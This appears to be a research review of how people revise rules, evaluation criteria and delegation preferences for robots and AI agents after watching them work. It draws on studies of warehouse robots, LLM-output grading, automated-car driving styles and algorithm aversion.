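Even a careful person may wrongly relax a rule if the harm it prevents is rare. Suppose a robot that ignores the speed limit hits somebody once in 100,000 trips, and the person who set the limit would accept 1,000 hours of delay to prevent one collision. Spread over 100,000 trips, that is 36 seconds per trip, so the limit is still justified if ignoring it would save 30 seconds per trip. But the chance of seeing a collision in 20 trips is only about 0.02%, so someone who watches the robot speed for 20 trips will almost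 certainly see no sign that the limit prevents anything.

### When relaxing is a correction and when it is a loss

Someone who relaxes a rule is most clearly correcting a mistake when they understood what the rule protected and misjudged only how much of a burden it would be. For example, the owner of the shared folder knew what could happen to a misplaced file and had only underestimated how many questions the agent would ask.

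Relaxing a rule is more likely to be a loss when the run shows only one side of the trade-off, as with the speed limit, or when the rule benefits someone other than the person choosing. People who work beside a robot may care a lot about being able to predict it. The comparisons made the robot less predictable, which Wilde and colleagues concede may not always be desirable. Participants saw how much time they would save, but no measure of how much predictability they would lose.

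Some rules also aren't the user's to relax. Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, gave 12 people a planning system based on a language model, with a slider to set the strictness of each rule between 0% and 100%. In one scenario, the user was a counsellor moving members of a family through a hospital, where safety protocols required the counsellor to escort each of them. One participant set two rules to 100% for the sake of patient safety but set the escort rule to 70%, and described this as negotiating instead of facing a binary choice. The system checks plans against a sample of the rules and includes less strict ones less often, so some plans could have escaped that check altogether. Another participant suggested that the system should warn users when a rule is too critical to change. (Wilde and colleagues intended their method only for rules that aren't mandatory, and a single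 click is a poor way to loosen one that is.)

People may also call a rule absolute and then find that they don't quite mean it. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) studied values that people say they would never trade away, such as the belief that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old forest. Asking people to think of counterexamples weakened these claims somewhat. These participants had to come up with a reason for an exception, whereas those in the warehouse only had to prefer the look of a shorter route. An exception that someone can explain seems to be better evidence that they are correcting the rule, although the exception could still be wrong.

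A practical check before relaxing a rule is to show the person the added risk as well as the benefit. If the screen showed "saves 30 seconds, and adds one expected collision per 100,000 trips", some people would still relax the speed limit. Those who wouldn't are worse off if they accepted the shortcut without seeing the risk.

### Rules that depend on the situation

A person who accepts a shortcut on one trip may not want the robot to take similar shortcuts everywhere. The warehouse software gives each rule a single weight for the whole site, so a person's answer about a trip to the charging area can also change a route to the loading docks that they have never seen. Using a single weight saves people from answering the same question for every route, but it works only if the rule matters equally on every trip.

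Evidence from driving suggests that people often rank the same rules differently in different situations. *ScenicRules* (2026) compared ranked lists of driving rules with human choices between pairs of drives in 92 scenarios. Rankings adapted to each scenario matched people's choices better than one ranking for all scenarios. Separate rankings have more freedom to fit the data, so some improvement was likely even if people's priorities stayed the same.

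In *I Want It That Way*, Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) watched ten people arrange meetings with a chatbot that turned their requests into constraints. One participant wanted a 15-minute break before any meeting that followed two hours of back-to-back meetings. When the researchers asked whether this was their usual practice, the participant said they would skip the break in some situations, such as when the rest of the day was free or when they had only listened in one of the earlier meetings. Giving the rule a lower weight would misrepresent this person's preference, because they wanted it applied in full on some days and not at all on others.

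### People also tighten rules

Later systems let people make their rules stricter or looser, and people did both. In the *VeriPlan* study, participants could use sliders to change how strict the rules were after seeing a plan and a list of the rules it broke. Six of the 12 participants tightened rules the planner had neglected and relaxed rules it was already following well.

*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the sliders with two categories, partly because users had struggled to interpret the percentages. A plan must never break a hard rule, while soft rules are preferences. Twelve people used the system to plan a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. Five of them turned soft rules into hard ones after seeing that a plan hadn't met them.

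This is good evidence that seeing an agent's work doesn't always make people more lenient, but it doesn't show that the preferences became more important to them. A person who makes a neglected rule stricter may care about it as much as before, but have learned that the planner ignores rules that aren't strict. Likewise, a person who relaxes a rule that the planner already follows may not care about it any less. In these systems, the strictness setting reflects both how people expect the agent to behave and how much they value the rule.

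How often people revise a rule depends partly on how much effort it takes. Participants in the *U-Define* study made significantly fewer changes when they could use only hard rules than when they could use both kinds. Each check of the hard rules took about three minutes, and several people said the all-or-nothing format left them less motivated to explore. In the warehouse study, participants could relax a rule with one click but could not tighten it.

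Sometimes people have to drop a requirement because no plan can meet all of them. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the smallest groups of goals that can't be achieved together and explains what the user would have to give up. For example, a parent who asks how to find time to cook dinner learns that they would need to cancel the children's sports match. The researchers tested it with a ready-made scenario about a parent's afternoon, so the study shows how explanations help people complete a planning task, but not whether people's own priorities change.

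Professional planners had less use for flexibility. Lee and colleagues also tested *U-Define* with six experts, including a construction superintendent with 32 years of experience and an accountant who managed research grants. The experts relied mostly on hard rules about things like regulations, budgets and deadlines, and often left soft preferences blank. But three found soft rules helpful for handling uncertainty or making small choices within those limits, such as how to set tables for different audiences.

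## Requirements people notice only when they see the work

The warehouse rules covered concerns people already had, such as speed and crowded areas. Watching an agent can also make people notice requirements they had never thought about. The owner of the shared folder, for example, had never considered links until the agent moved a spreadsheet and broke a colleague's link.

In the scoring model from earlier, this adds a new term to the sum. Take two runs that each involved six questions and one misfiled document. At 1 point per question and 10 per misfiled document, both runs score −16. Changing those two weights can never separate the runs, because they are identical on both features. If the owner clearly prefers the run that left every link intact, the model needs a third feature:

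score = −1 × questions − 10 × misfiled documents − 15 × broken links

The run that broke a link now scores −31. The owner could not have revealed those 15 points by answering a questionnaire that covered only questions and misfiled documents. An open question such as "What else would bother you?" might have revealed them, but only if the owner thought of links.

The owner may always have minded broken links without thinking about them, or may have started to mind when they saw one. Either way, their stated preference was incomplete until they saw the run.

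### Prototypes and specifications

Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone delegated work to agents. In *Requirements That Handle IKIWISI, COTS, and Rapid Change* (2000), Barry Boehm abbreviated "I'll know it when I see it" as IKIWISI. This is a typical reply when developers ask people to specify an interactive system in advance. One remedy is to build a rough working prototype and let people react to it.

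Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt had already compared the two approaches in *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (1984). Seven student teams each built the same small tool for estimating the cost of software projects, in 2,000 to 4,000 lines of code. Four teams wrote a specification first, and three began with a prototype. The programs performed about equally well, but the prototyping teams wrote about 40% less code and spent about 45% less effort. Their programs were easier to learn and use, but somewhat less functional and robust. The specifying teams produced more coherent designs and software that was easier to integrate.

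It makes sense that prototypes helped most with ease of use, which is hard to judge from a written description. But the experiment had only seven teams, and it compared their finished programs without recording which requirements people noticed along the way. It is therefore stronger evidence that prototypes help than that people notice some requirements only when they see the work.

### Grading that changes the criteria

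More direct evidence comes from people who judge the output of language models. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners each spend up to 40 minutes with a tool for writing automatic checks. A language model had gone through 100 tweets, picked out up to three well-known people or things from each, and described each one in a sentence. Participants gave these outputs a thumbs up or down and chose the criteria a good output should meet. The tool then turned the criteria into code or instructions for a second model.

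Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they had not anticipated. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them, for example, at first rejected any output in which the model had extracted a name that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues called these changes criteria drift.

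Even an explicit instruction turned out to be incomplete. The model was told not to use hashtags, but some outputs included the company name from a hashtag without the symbol, such as "Nike" for "#Nike". One participant hadn't considered whether that was acceptable and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another wanted Nike left out altogether, while a third wanted it included without the symbol. The tool gave both of them the same check for the hashtag character, which suited only the third participant.

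Shankar and colleagues describe a circular problem: people need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading. Two participants graded between five and ten outputs before choosing any criteria. They found this useful, and one noticed rules that were missing from the model's instructions, but participants who graded first still refined their criteria as they graded more. Another participant, who had started with criteria, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

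Several people went back and changed earlier grades. One person instead twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with previous grades, which makes that person's grades look more stable than their criteria were.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine their criteria before judging outputs. They also doubt that more time would help, because participants adapted their criteria to whatever the model produced. The study followed nine people for one session each, which is too little to establish either claim in general. It also had no retest group, so some of the changed grades may be noise. The better evidence of drift comes from cases where a person writes down a new requirement and can point to the output that prompted it, because noise is a poor explanation for those.

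### Refining criteria or fitting them to the examples

The harder objection is that people may be describing the examples in front of them. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recorded people's criteria before and after they saw any outputs. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten people who had used such services. Each person read a request to a language model, such as one for advice on losing weight, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then saw three answers and could add to or refine their criteria.

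Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand. Afterwards, they each wrote or refined an average of 4.2. The mathematics teachers went from no criteria about visual formatting to an average of 1.8 each.

Some new criteria came from mistakes in the answers. After an answer recommended potentially harmful diets, one dietitian added that answers should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. Others closely resembled features of the answers. After one answer opened by calling a product a poor choice for the person asking, a dietitian required answers to say "right away" whether something is an ideal choice.

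Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this change in people's criteria is genuine drift and how much is overfitting. A machine learning model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. The researchers also gave the task to five language models, which mostly based their new criteria on what was already in the answers. People did this too, but they also wrote criteria about what was missing or wrong. This suggests that people were doing more than describing the examples, but it doesn't show which of their criteria would apply to other answers.

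How a criterion arose doesn't reliably show whether it reflects a real preference. A teacher who first thinks about layout when they see a clear one may sincerely want clear layouts from then on. A criterion prompted by a mistake may also be less new than it seems. When dietitians ruled out the paleo diet, they were extending criteria they had already written about diets to avoid.

A better test is whether people still apply the criterion to outputs that didn't suggest it. Researchers could randomly assign people to see answers with or without bullet points, then ask both groups to judge a new set. If only the people who had seen bullet points wanted them, the examples would have shaped the criterion. Szymanski and colleagues showed everyone the same three answers for each request, so we can't tell from their study whether the examples shaped people's criteria or revealed ones they already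 had.

*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence of overfitting. Fifteen practitioners at one company wrote criteria for an AI judge and ran 131 evaluations across several tasks. When the judge assessed outputs one at a time, their most common change was to make a criterion more specific (37% of refinements). One task was to define a good summary, using an article about the auction of a film costume. One participant's criterion required the summary to describe the dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with its price and the date, so it would reject every good summary of any other article.

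However, participants were also trying to get the judge to agree with them, so a very narrow criterion may have been meant to correct a judge that kept getting things wrong, not to describe what the person valued. The strictness settings in the planning studies had the same problem. After reading the judge's explanations, some participants instead moved their own expected results towards the judge's. One said the judge had exposed gaps in a quick assessment. Such changes could be corrections or deference, and the changed answers alone don't show which.

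People's criteria may never settle. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Chen and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 practitioners try to improve the scores a language model gave to records such as essays, CVs and patient records. The practitioners found their criteria gradually, and one wondered, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" The researchers then built Attune, a system that compares records and proposes criteria based on their differences.

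Eight experts tried Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each, and five of them added one or two criteria of their own. An emergency surgeon added age after noticing that the same blood loss is more serious in a child. A teaching assistant scoring essays added opening hooks and grammatical errors. After this first inspection, participants rarely went back to the list of criteria. They spent most of their remaining effort on how the criteria should combine into scores, so in the model's terms, they had mostly settled the features and were adjusting the weights.

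This is only weak evidence against the idea that criteria keep drifting indefinitely. Chopra and colleagues gave people a ready-made list, which may have covered what mattered or discouraged them from looking further. The records also stayed the same throughout the session. Shankar and colleagues expect criteria to change as new kinds of output arrive, and nothing in the Attune study contradicts that. Criteria may well stabilize within one batch of work and need revising for the next.

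Szymanski and colleagues want experts to write criteria before they see any outputs, so that the outputs don't narrow their standards, whereas Shankar and colleagues want people to refine criteria while they grade. People can do both by first writing down the criteria they already have, then marking any they add after seeing outputs. The added criteria are the ones that need testing on fresh examples.

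### Watching how an agent works

Nearly all of this evidence concerns outputs, such as summaries, essays and lists of names. The little evidence about process comes mainly from remarks people made while watching an agent.

*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a prototyping study of how people want a task done. Computer use agents operate websites and other software by clicking and typing as a person would. Fourteen employees of a technology company had 30 minutes to design one that placed orders on a coffee chain's website. They decided when the agent should ask for input and how much it should display, then watched it work in a real account with payment details attached.

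One participant saw the agent enter the account password to make a purchase. "It just entered it for me," the participant said, calling this "not the most comfortable thing". The objection was to the process, and the participant would have wanted the agent to ask even if the purchase had gone through perfectly. The researchers had filled in the agent's information about the user beforehand, and some participants overlooked what it contained until they looked into it or saw the agent use it.

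This requirement could have been found without a run. In an earlier stage of the same project, the researchers interviewed 12 other people about designing agents, and two mentioned passwords when discussing what an agent might handle. A questionnaire based on those interviews could have asked about passwords directly. One person may overlook a feature that somebody else knows about, so collecting objections from many people should leave fewer surprises for each new user, though it can't help with features that nobody has met yet.

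Two other participants changed their minds for a different reason. One had the agent ask for a lot of input, then decided this was "too much work for the user". Another had it display as much information as possible and found this produced "way too much text". Both knew about interruptions and text when they made their choices, and they learned from the run how much of each to expect. They are more like the people who relaxed their warehouse rules than like the participant who noticed the password.

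People also missed things that happened during the run, and some paused the agent to keep up. One participant, who had turned off the on-screen preview of the agent's actions, didn't realise that it had put four croissants in the basket. Another, who had asked for drinks with oat milk, saw only the names of the agent's actions as it went through the menu one category at a time, and couldn't tell what its strategy was or whether it was working correctly. People can watch an agent do something they would object to and not object, because the display didn't show it.

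In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) observed a larger group of 31 people who had never used an agent. Each did two tasks with one or both of the commercial agents Operator and Manus. The tasks were planning a holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend 2,000 dollars on personal or professional development.

The agents often worked in ways people did not expect. Manus surprised one participant by building slides in HTML. Operator repeatedly asked people to take over and sign in to Google Slides, and a participant who had not yet seen any slides complained that it was "throwing the job back at me". On the holiday task, another participant objected that the agent had never asked whether they wanted one bed or two, or what view they wanted from the room.

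One participant explained that such gaps arise when information is so obvious to a person that they never mention it, and the agent has no reason to ask: "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". The person discovers the omission when the work comes back wrong. People also struggled to put into words some preferences they were aware of. Many wanted to choose their own flights because their choice depended on a mix of frequent-flyer miles, stops and departure times.

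People sometimes welcome a method they didn't expect. One participant had expected to supply the source material for the slides and was delighted when the agent did the research itself. When people do dislike a method, their reason may concern the result. Someone might object to an agent making slides in HTML because they can't follow what it is doing, or because they expect the finished slides to be hard to edit. Showing people recordings of two methods that produce identical, equally editable slides would help separate these reasons. Shome and colleagues were instead studying what makes agents hard to use. They didn't ask people in advance how the agent should work, so we can't measure how much anyone's preferences about the method changed.

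Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Someone who sees an agent get stuck may blame its method, even if they would not have objected to the same method had it worked.

Participants also disagreed about what they wanted to see, with some preferring only the finished work and others wanting progress updates so they could supervise. If one person notices a new requirement, that is therefore a reason to ask the next person about it, but not to impose it on them.

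### Why earlier grades need another look

When people notice a requirement partway through grading, their earlier grades mean something different from their later ones. Suppose the owner of the shared folder grades ten runs as good or bad, and the agent's developer releases a new version after run 6. Runs 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10 each break a link, and nothing else goes wrong in any run. The owner first notices a broken link in run 8, and from then on grades any run that breaks one as bad.

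| Runs | Grades as first given | After regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Old version (runs 1–6) | 6 of 6 good | 3 of 6 good |
| New version (runs 7–10) | 2 of 4 good | 2 of 4 good |
| All runs that broke a link | 3 of 5 good | 0 of 5 good |

Both versions broke a link in half their runs, but the original grades make the new version look much worse. In those grades, the owner approved three of the five runs with a broken link, so software that learned from them might wrongly treat broken links as if they hardly mattered to the owner.

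After adding a requirement, the owner only has to regrade the runs graded as good, because an extra requirement can turn a good grade into a bad one but not the reverse. When people loosen a criterion, as the two participants did with proper nouns, they need to regrade the bad runs instead. In both cases, they need to know what the agent did. The owner can't tell from a tidy folder which links broke in run 2 unless somebody checks them or the agent kept a log.

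The new criterion is worth trying on a few fresh runs before regrading. A criterion that fits only the run that prompted it, like the one about Vivien Leigh's dress, would make the earlier grades worse.

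## Mistaken beliefs about one's own wishes: the case of driving style

People can also know which features matter to them and still be wrong about how much of each they want. Drivers know, for example, that a car can leave a larger or smaller gap to the one in front, but they may be wrong about which gap they would prefer. Someone who tells an automated car to "drive like me" assumes that they know how they drive and that they would like to be driven that way. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested both assumptions with 15 students.

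### Riding in a copy of one's own driving

The participants first drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. After a short practice, they spent 15 to 20 minutes on a 9.6-mile track with 14 driving tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car or turning left at a traffic light. The researchers asked them to drive as they would on real roads and to treat speed limits as they usually did.

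In a later session, the same people rode through some of these tasks as passengers. They experienced four versions of each: an aggressive style, a defensive style, another participant's driving, and a replay of their own. The researchers did not tell them that their own driving was among the four, and avoided the phrase "driving style" throughout.

In pilot sessions, people recognised their own driving from quirks of the simulator, such as a tight brake that made them stop too early. To disguise the replay, the researchers adjusted the brake and steering, smoothed out some of the side-to-side wobble, changed the scenery and the other cars, and shuffled the order of the tasks.

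After riding through all four versions of a task, participants rated each for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also calculated a defensiveness score for every drive from measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed at an intersection.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How many people preferred a style other than their own on at least one task? | 9 of 15 |
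| How many chose the style they believed was closest to their own? | 80% to 93%, depending on the task |
| How closely did the preferred style match the one people believed was theirs? | Correlation of 0.86 |
| How many failed to identify their own style? | 46% to 67%, depending on the task |
| How closely did the style people believed was theirs match their actual one? | Correlation of 0.40 |

On average, participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

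### How strong the evidence is

Nine out of 15 is weak evidence by itself because occasional mistakes could produce it, as with the warehouse shortcuts. If everyone preferred their own style but had a one-in-five chance of picking another by mistake on each task, 59% of people (1 − 0.8⁴), or about nine of the 15, would pick another style at least once in four tasks.

The direction of the difference is more informative, because participants chose a more defensive style than their own, while random choices would have given them a slightly more aggressive one. The scores are scaled so that the average participant should be near zero, and the aggressive car was further from zero (−1.24, averaged over the four tasks) than the defensive car (0.65). The difference between participants' chosen style and their own was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the test treated about sixty choices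 by 15 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

The effect also varied by task and was significant for only two of the four: a lane change with a fast car approaching from behind and a left turn at a traffic light. On another lane-changing task, people on average preferred a style more aggressive than their own. Several had driven that stretch very cautiously, and one complained that the replay left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably". So people who had driven very cautiously sometimes wanted less caution as passengers.

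Participants had some idea of how they drove. Between a third and a half recognised their own style on a given task, compared with the quarter or so expected from guessing among four options. Some of those who failed may have been right about their everyday driving, since the replay came from a single session in an unfamiliar simulator. The simulator had no motion feedback, so passengers couldn't feel the car brake or turn, and the disguise may have removed habits that people would have recognised as their own.

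The correlation of 0.86 has another possible explanation. Participants rated how much they liked each style and how similar it was to their own in the same interview. Someone who enjoys a ride may conclude that it resembles their own driving because they think of themselves as a good driver. In that case, their liking for the ride would explain their belief about their driving, rather than the reverse. If the researchers had asked participants, before showing them any styles, how much distance they keep, they could have checked whether the answers predicted later preferences.

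The researchers also didn't ask people before the ride how they wanted to be driven. The study therefore shows that people drive differently from how they like to be driven. It doesn't show that their wishes changed, or exactly what they wanted, since their favorite of the four styles may still be far from their ideal.

### What "drive like me" asks for

Suppose a woman keeps 20 metres behind the car in front, believes she keeps 30, and feels comfortable as a passenger at 30. She tells her new car to drive like her, and it copies her recorded driving. She complains that the car follows too closely and doesn't drive like her. The manufacturer can prove from the recordings that it does, but she was asking for a 30-metre gap and described it incorrectly.

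A driver may also be right about how she drives and still dislike a car that copies her. When she follows closely, she can see the brake lights ahead and has a foot near the pedal, while as a passenger she has to trust that the car will react. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. She has one preference as a driver and another as a passenger, and her only mistake was expecting them to be the same.

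Asking customers whether the car drives like them won't reveal either problem. If people tend to see their own style in whatever they like, most owners of a comfortable car will say yes, even if it copies their driving poorly. Basu and colleagues consider this tendency good for acceptance, and it probably is, but it also means that a "yes" is no evidence that the car has learned the person's driving.

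People often give agents the same instruction for tasks other than driving. If the owner of the shared folder tells the agent to name files "the way I do", the agent can study hundreds of existing names, but many of them will be the hurried names that made the folder need tidying.

### Learning from what people demonstrate

Engineers often have a robot learn from demonstrations instead of verbal instructions. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for weights on factors such as travel time and following distance that would make the demonstrated trajectory score better than the alternatives. If a driver saves ten seconds by following closely, the method infers that they value the ten seconds more than the extra distance. A car that uses these weights to drive that person will keep making this trade, even if the person would refuse it as a passenger. More recordings of their driving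 would not fix this, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the person's preference as a driver.

Demonstrations can also mislead because people cannot always do what they would like the robot to do. A common model makes this assumption visible:

probability of demonstrating T = e^score(T) ÷ the sum of e^score over all trajectories the person could have shown

A man with an unsteady hand might be unable to move more smoothly than a 6 on a roughness scale from 0 to 10. If he demonstrates a 6 and the robot assumes he could have shown anything from 0 to 10, his choice suggests that he hardly cares about roughness. If the robot instead assumes he could only have shown 6 to 10, it should infer that he wants the movement as smooth as possible, because he chose the smoothest one available to him.

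*I Know What You Meant* (2020) tested this idea in a user study with three robot-arm tasks. A robot programmed to assume that people could demonstrate anything learned to copy their limited demonstrations. The robot came closer to what people wanted when it was programmed to underestimate their abilities, by comparing each demonstration with similar but simpler ones.

Limited ability probably explains part of a newer result. *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration* (Hertel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies. In the larger one, 20 people demonstrated household tasks, such as putting a dish in a dishwasher, and then explored different ways for the robot to repeat them. ELSP, the publisher, reports that people wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had, and showed no general preference for human-like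 motion. How smooth they wanted it to be varied by task, and preferences differed between people.

Leaving a larger gap on a motorway takes no special skill, so limited ability is a poor explanation for the driving results. The change of role and people's mistaken beliefs about their own driving seem more likely, and these call for a different remedy. A robot can correct for an unsteady hand if it has information about the person's limits, but it can't infer from driving data alone how someone feels in the passenger seat. It needs other evidence, such as people's choices between trajectories. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), users preferred training a robot with a demonstration and comparisons to training it with demonstrations alone.

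### Later driving studies

In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) repeated the secret replay with better equipment. Their simulator was a full car cabin on a moving platform, which let passengers feel the curves. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. The remaining 32 drove a winding country road, supposedly to get to know it, while the researchers secretly recorded their steering. The software controlled the speed even while they drove, so the replays differed mainly in steering.

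Participants then rode along the same road in four driving styles, in clear weather and in rain. The researchers based the passive and sporty styles on the 15th and 85th percentiles of an earlier sample of real drivers. In the third style, the car kept to the centre of the lane, and the fourth was the replay.

| Style | Comfort (out of 10) | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
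| Passive | 8.40 | 8.34 | 3.95 |
| Centre of the lane | 7.92 | 7.94 | 3.89 |
| Replay of own driving | 7.06 | 6.96 | 3.55 |
| Sporty | 5.80 | 5.73 | 3.04 |

People rated the passive style significantly higher than a replay of their own driving on all three measures. This supports Basu's main finding and answers the objection about missing motion. But a replay contains a person's steering errors as well as their style, and half the participants had never used a simulator before. The car that kept to the centre of the lane also got higher average ratings than the replay, although people don't normally drive like that. So people may have disliked the replay partly because the steering was imprecise.

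At the end, only 18% of participants said they had clearly recognised their own driving, while 59% had noticed partial similarities. But when they had to label each ride right after it, they called 48% of the replays "similar to mine". The way researchers ask evidently affects how well people appear to know their own driving.

In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), fourteen participants drove a simulated motorway, then rode in an automated car and changed its settings on a screen until they were comfortable. This meant they did not have to choose the least bad of four styles. The style they chose was slower and smoother than their own driving, stayed closer to the centre of the lane and kept larger distances.

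Participants chose only part of that difference. They could change settings such as the following distance and the sideways acceleration, but not how precisely the car kept to its lane. A computer will usually keep to a lane more precisely than a person, whatever the person wants. Shah and colleagues also report that the preferred style was often "inversely related" to a person's own driving, based on a measure of similarity that was negative for most people. A uniform shift can produce this result even if the fastest drivers didn't choose the slowest cars. If everyone drives at 120 km/h and sets the car to 110, and the analysis compares both with the overall average of 115, every manual drive is above average and every automated one is below it.

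*The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust* found that both careful and aggressive drivers trusted careful cars more than aggressive ones. But aggressive drivers trusted aggressive cars more than careful drivers did, so people's own style still helps predict what they will tolerate. Age may also matter. Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, describe a 2018 experiment by Hartwich and colleagues. Drivers aged 25 to 35 were more comfortable with familiar styles, while those aged 65 to 84 preferred a style faster than their own, so making every car more cautious than its owner would suit neither group.

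### Preferences over repeated rides

Much of this caution could be a reaction to new technology. Haselberger and colleagues suggest that people may accept more aggressive driving as they come to trust the technology. If so, a preference recorded on the first ride would become outdated, because it partly reflects what the passenger believes about the car.

Peng and colleagues found signs of change within a single ride. They took 27 people aged over 60 on a 20-minute trip through Delft in a van that seemed to drive itself, though a hidden person was driving it as smoothly as possible. Some felt uneasy at first because the experience was new, and many reported feeling more comfortable as the ride went on. Participants also compared the van's driving with their own, and one called it "quite similar to mine", although nobody had measured how that participant drove. Participants gave these accounts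 in interviews after the ride, and growing comfort with one style doesn't show that they would have chosen a different style by the end.

Over a longer period, people's reactions look fairly stable. In *Long-term One-year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*, 28 people took two simulated rides and repeated them a year later, pressing a lever to show how uncomfortable they felt. The correlations between the two years ranged from 0.62 to 0.82, so those who were most uncomfortable the first time tended to be so again. These correlations don't show whether the whole group became more relaxed, because they would be the same if everyone's discomfort had fallen by 20 points out of 100. The results are also weak evidence about people who take automated rides every day, since the participants went a year without one.

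To find out whether riding changes people's preferred following distance, researchers would need to ask them before their first ride and again after their tenth, telling them to assume the same accident rate both times.

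## How much people delegate and supervise after watching an agent

*Older users' acceptance of an assistive robot* (Beer, Prakash and colleagues, 2017) came close to this design. The researchers asked 12 people aged 68 to 79 to imagine that they needed help at home, and to say for each of 58 tasks whether they would rather have that help from a person or a robot. Participants answered before and after watching a household robot work, and both times the researchers asked them to assume that the robot could do every task as well as a person.

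The two-armed, wheeled robot worked by itself in a Georgia Tech research house. It brought participants a bottle of medicine and moved three objects from a table into a basket. It also failed to turn off a light, learned from the failure, and then succeeded.

### A shift that participants hardly noticed

Answers moved significantly on 18 of the 58 tasks, always towards the robot. Any rise in the median answer was one point on a five-point scale, for example from leaning towards a person to having no preference. Participants still preferred people for personal care and leisure activities.

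Of the 58 tests, 18 were significant, compared with about three expected by chance alone. But people who favoured the robot for one task tended to favour it for others (internal consistency was 0.98 out of a possible 1). The 18 results are therefore closer to a single finding, that people came to view robots more favourably in general, than to 18 separate ones. The study also had no group that answered twice without seeing the robot. The researchers told participants that the interviewers had not designed the robot, to discourage answers meant to please. They also said that the robot could do more than it showed, which may have raised the ratings.

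The instruction to assume human-level performance makes the result harder to explain. If participants followed it, they already assumed the robot was competent, so seeing that competence should not have changed their answers. Perhaps they couldn't really believe in such a robot until they saw one. Or they may have learned something the instruction didn't cover, such as how it feels to have a large machine moving around the living room. The first explanation is a change of belief about the agent and the second is closer to discovering a preference, but the questionnaire can't distinguish between them.

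In the closing interview, participants said their opinions had hardly changed. Beer and colleagues suggest that the interview questions were too general to reveal the changes measured by the specific items. But the participants may have been right, since most people would not call a one-point shift on fewer than a third of the tasks a change of opinion.

In the interviews, eight of the 12 participants wanted the robot to bring the whole bottle of medicine instead of individual pills, and four of them said this seemed more reliable. They were willing to delegate the fetching but not the counting. One participant would hand over the counting too if the robot were some day "thinking more clearly than I". Nobody objected outright to a robot making mistakes while it learned, though four people said this depended on it not damaging the home. Seven complained about the robot's speed at the light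 switch.

### When seeing errors puts people off

In other experiments, people became much less willing to delegate after watching a machine make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 people in total. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model also predicted this from the same information.

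The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were, one saw the model's forecasts and errors, one did both, and one did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's forecasts for ten more students. After choosing, they rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5.

| What people saw first | Confidence in the model | Confidence in their own forecasts |
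|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own forecasts | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's forecasts | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

People who had seen the model's errors were less confident in it and less likely to bet on it, even though it would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own forecasts only $1.38. The same thing happened when people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, a task on which human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model. It also happened when the alternative to the model was another person's forecasts.

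Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who hadn't seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

Part of the change was a reasonable correction. In the largest study, people with no experience of the airline task expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17. The actual numbers were 6 and 2. People who had seen both sets of forecasts expected about 16 and 9, roughly half as many in each case, so they still expected the model to do almost twice as well as they would. They had less confidence in the model than the group that had seen nothing, but almost the same confidence in their own forecasts (2.90 against 2.92).

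Beliefs about accuracy therefore don't fully explain the aversion. Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which may also contribute. If they expect a person to learn from an error but a machine to keep making it, they will hold the error against the machine more. The older adults, by contrast, watched the robot fail and then learn.

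The participants also started with different expectations. The older adults were surprised by how much the robot could do, while the forecasters had expected far too much of the model. Watching an agent may simply move people's opinions towards what they see, raising them if they expected little and lowering them if they expected near perfection. The two sets of experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this. Researchers could test it by randomly giving people high or low expectations of the same agent before they watch it.

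### Keeping some control

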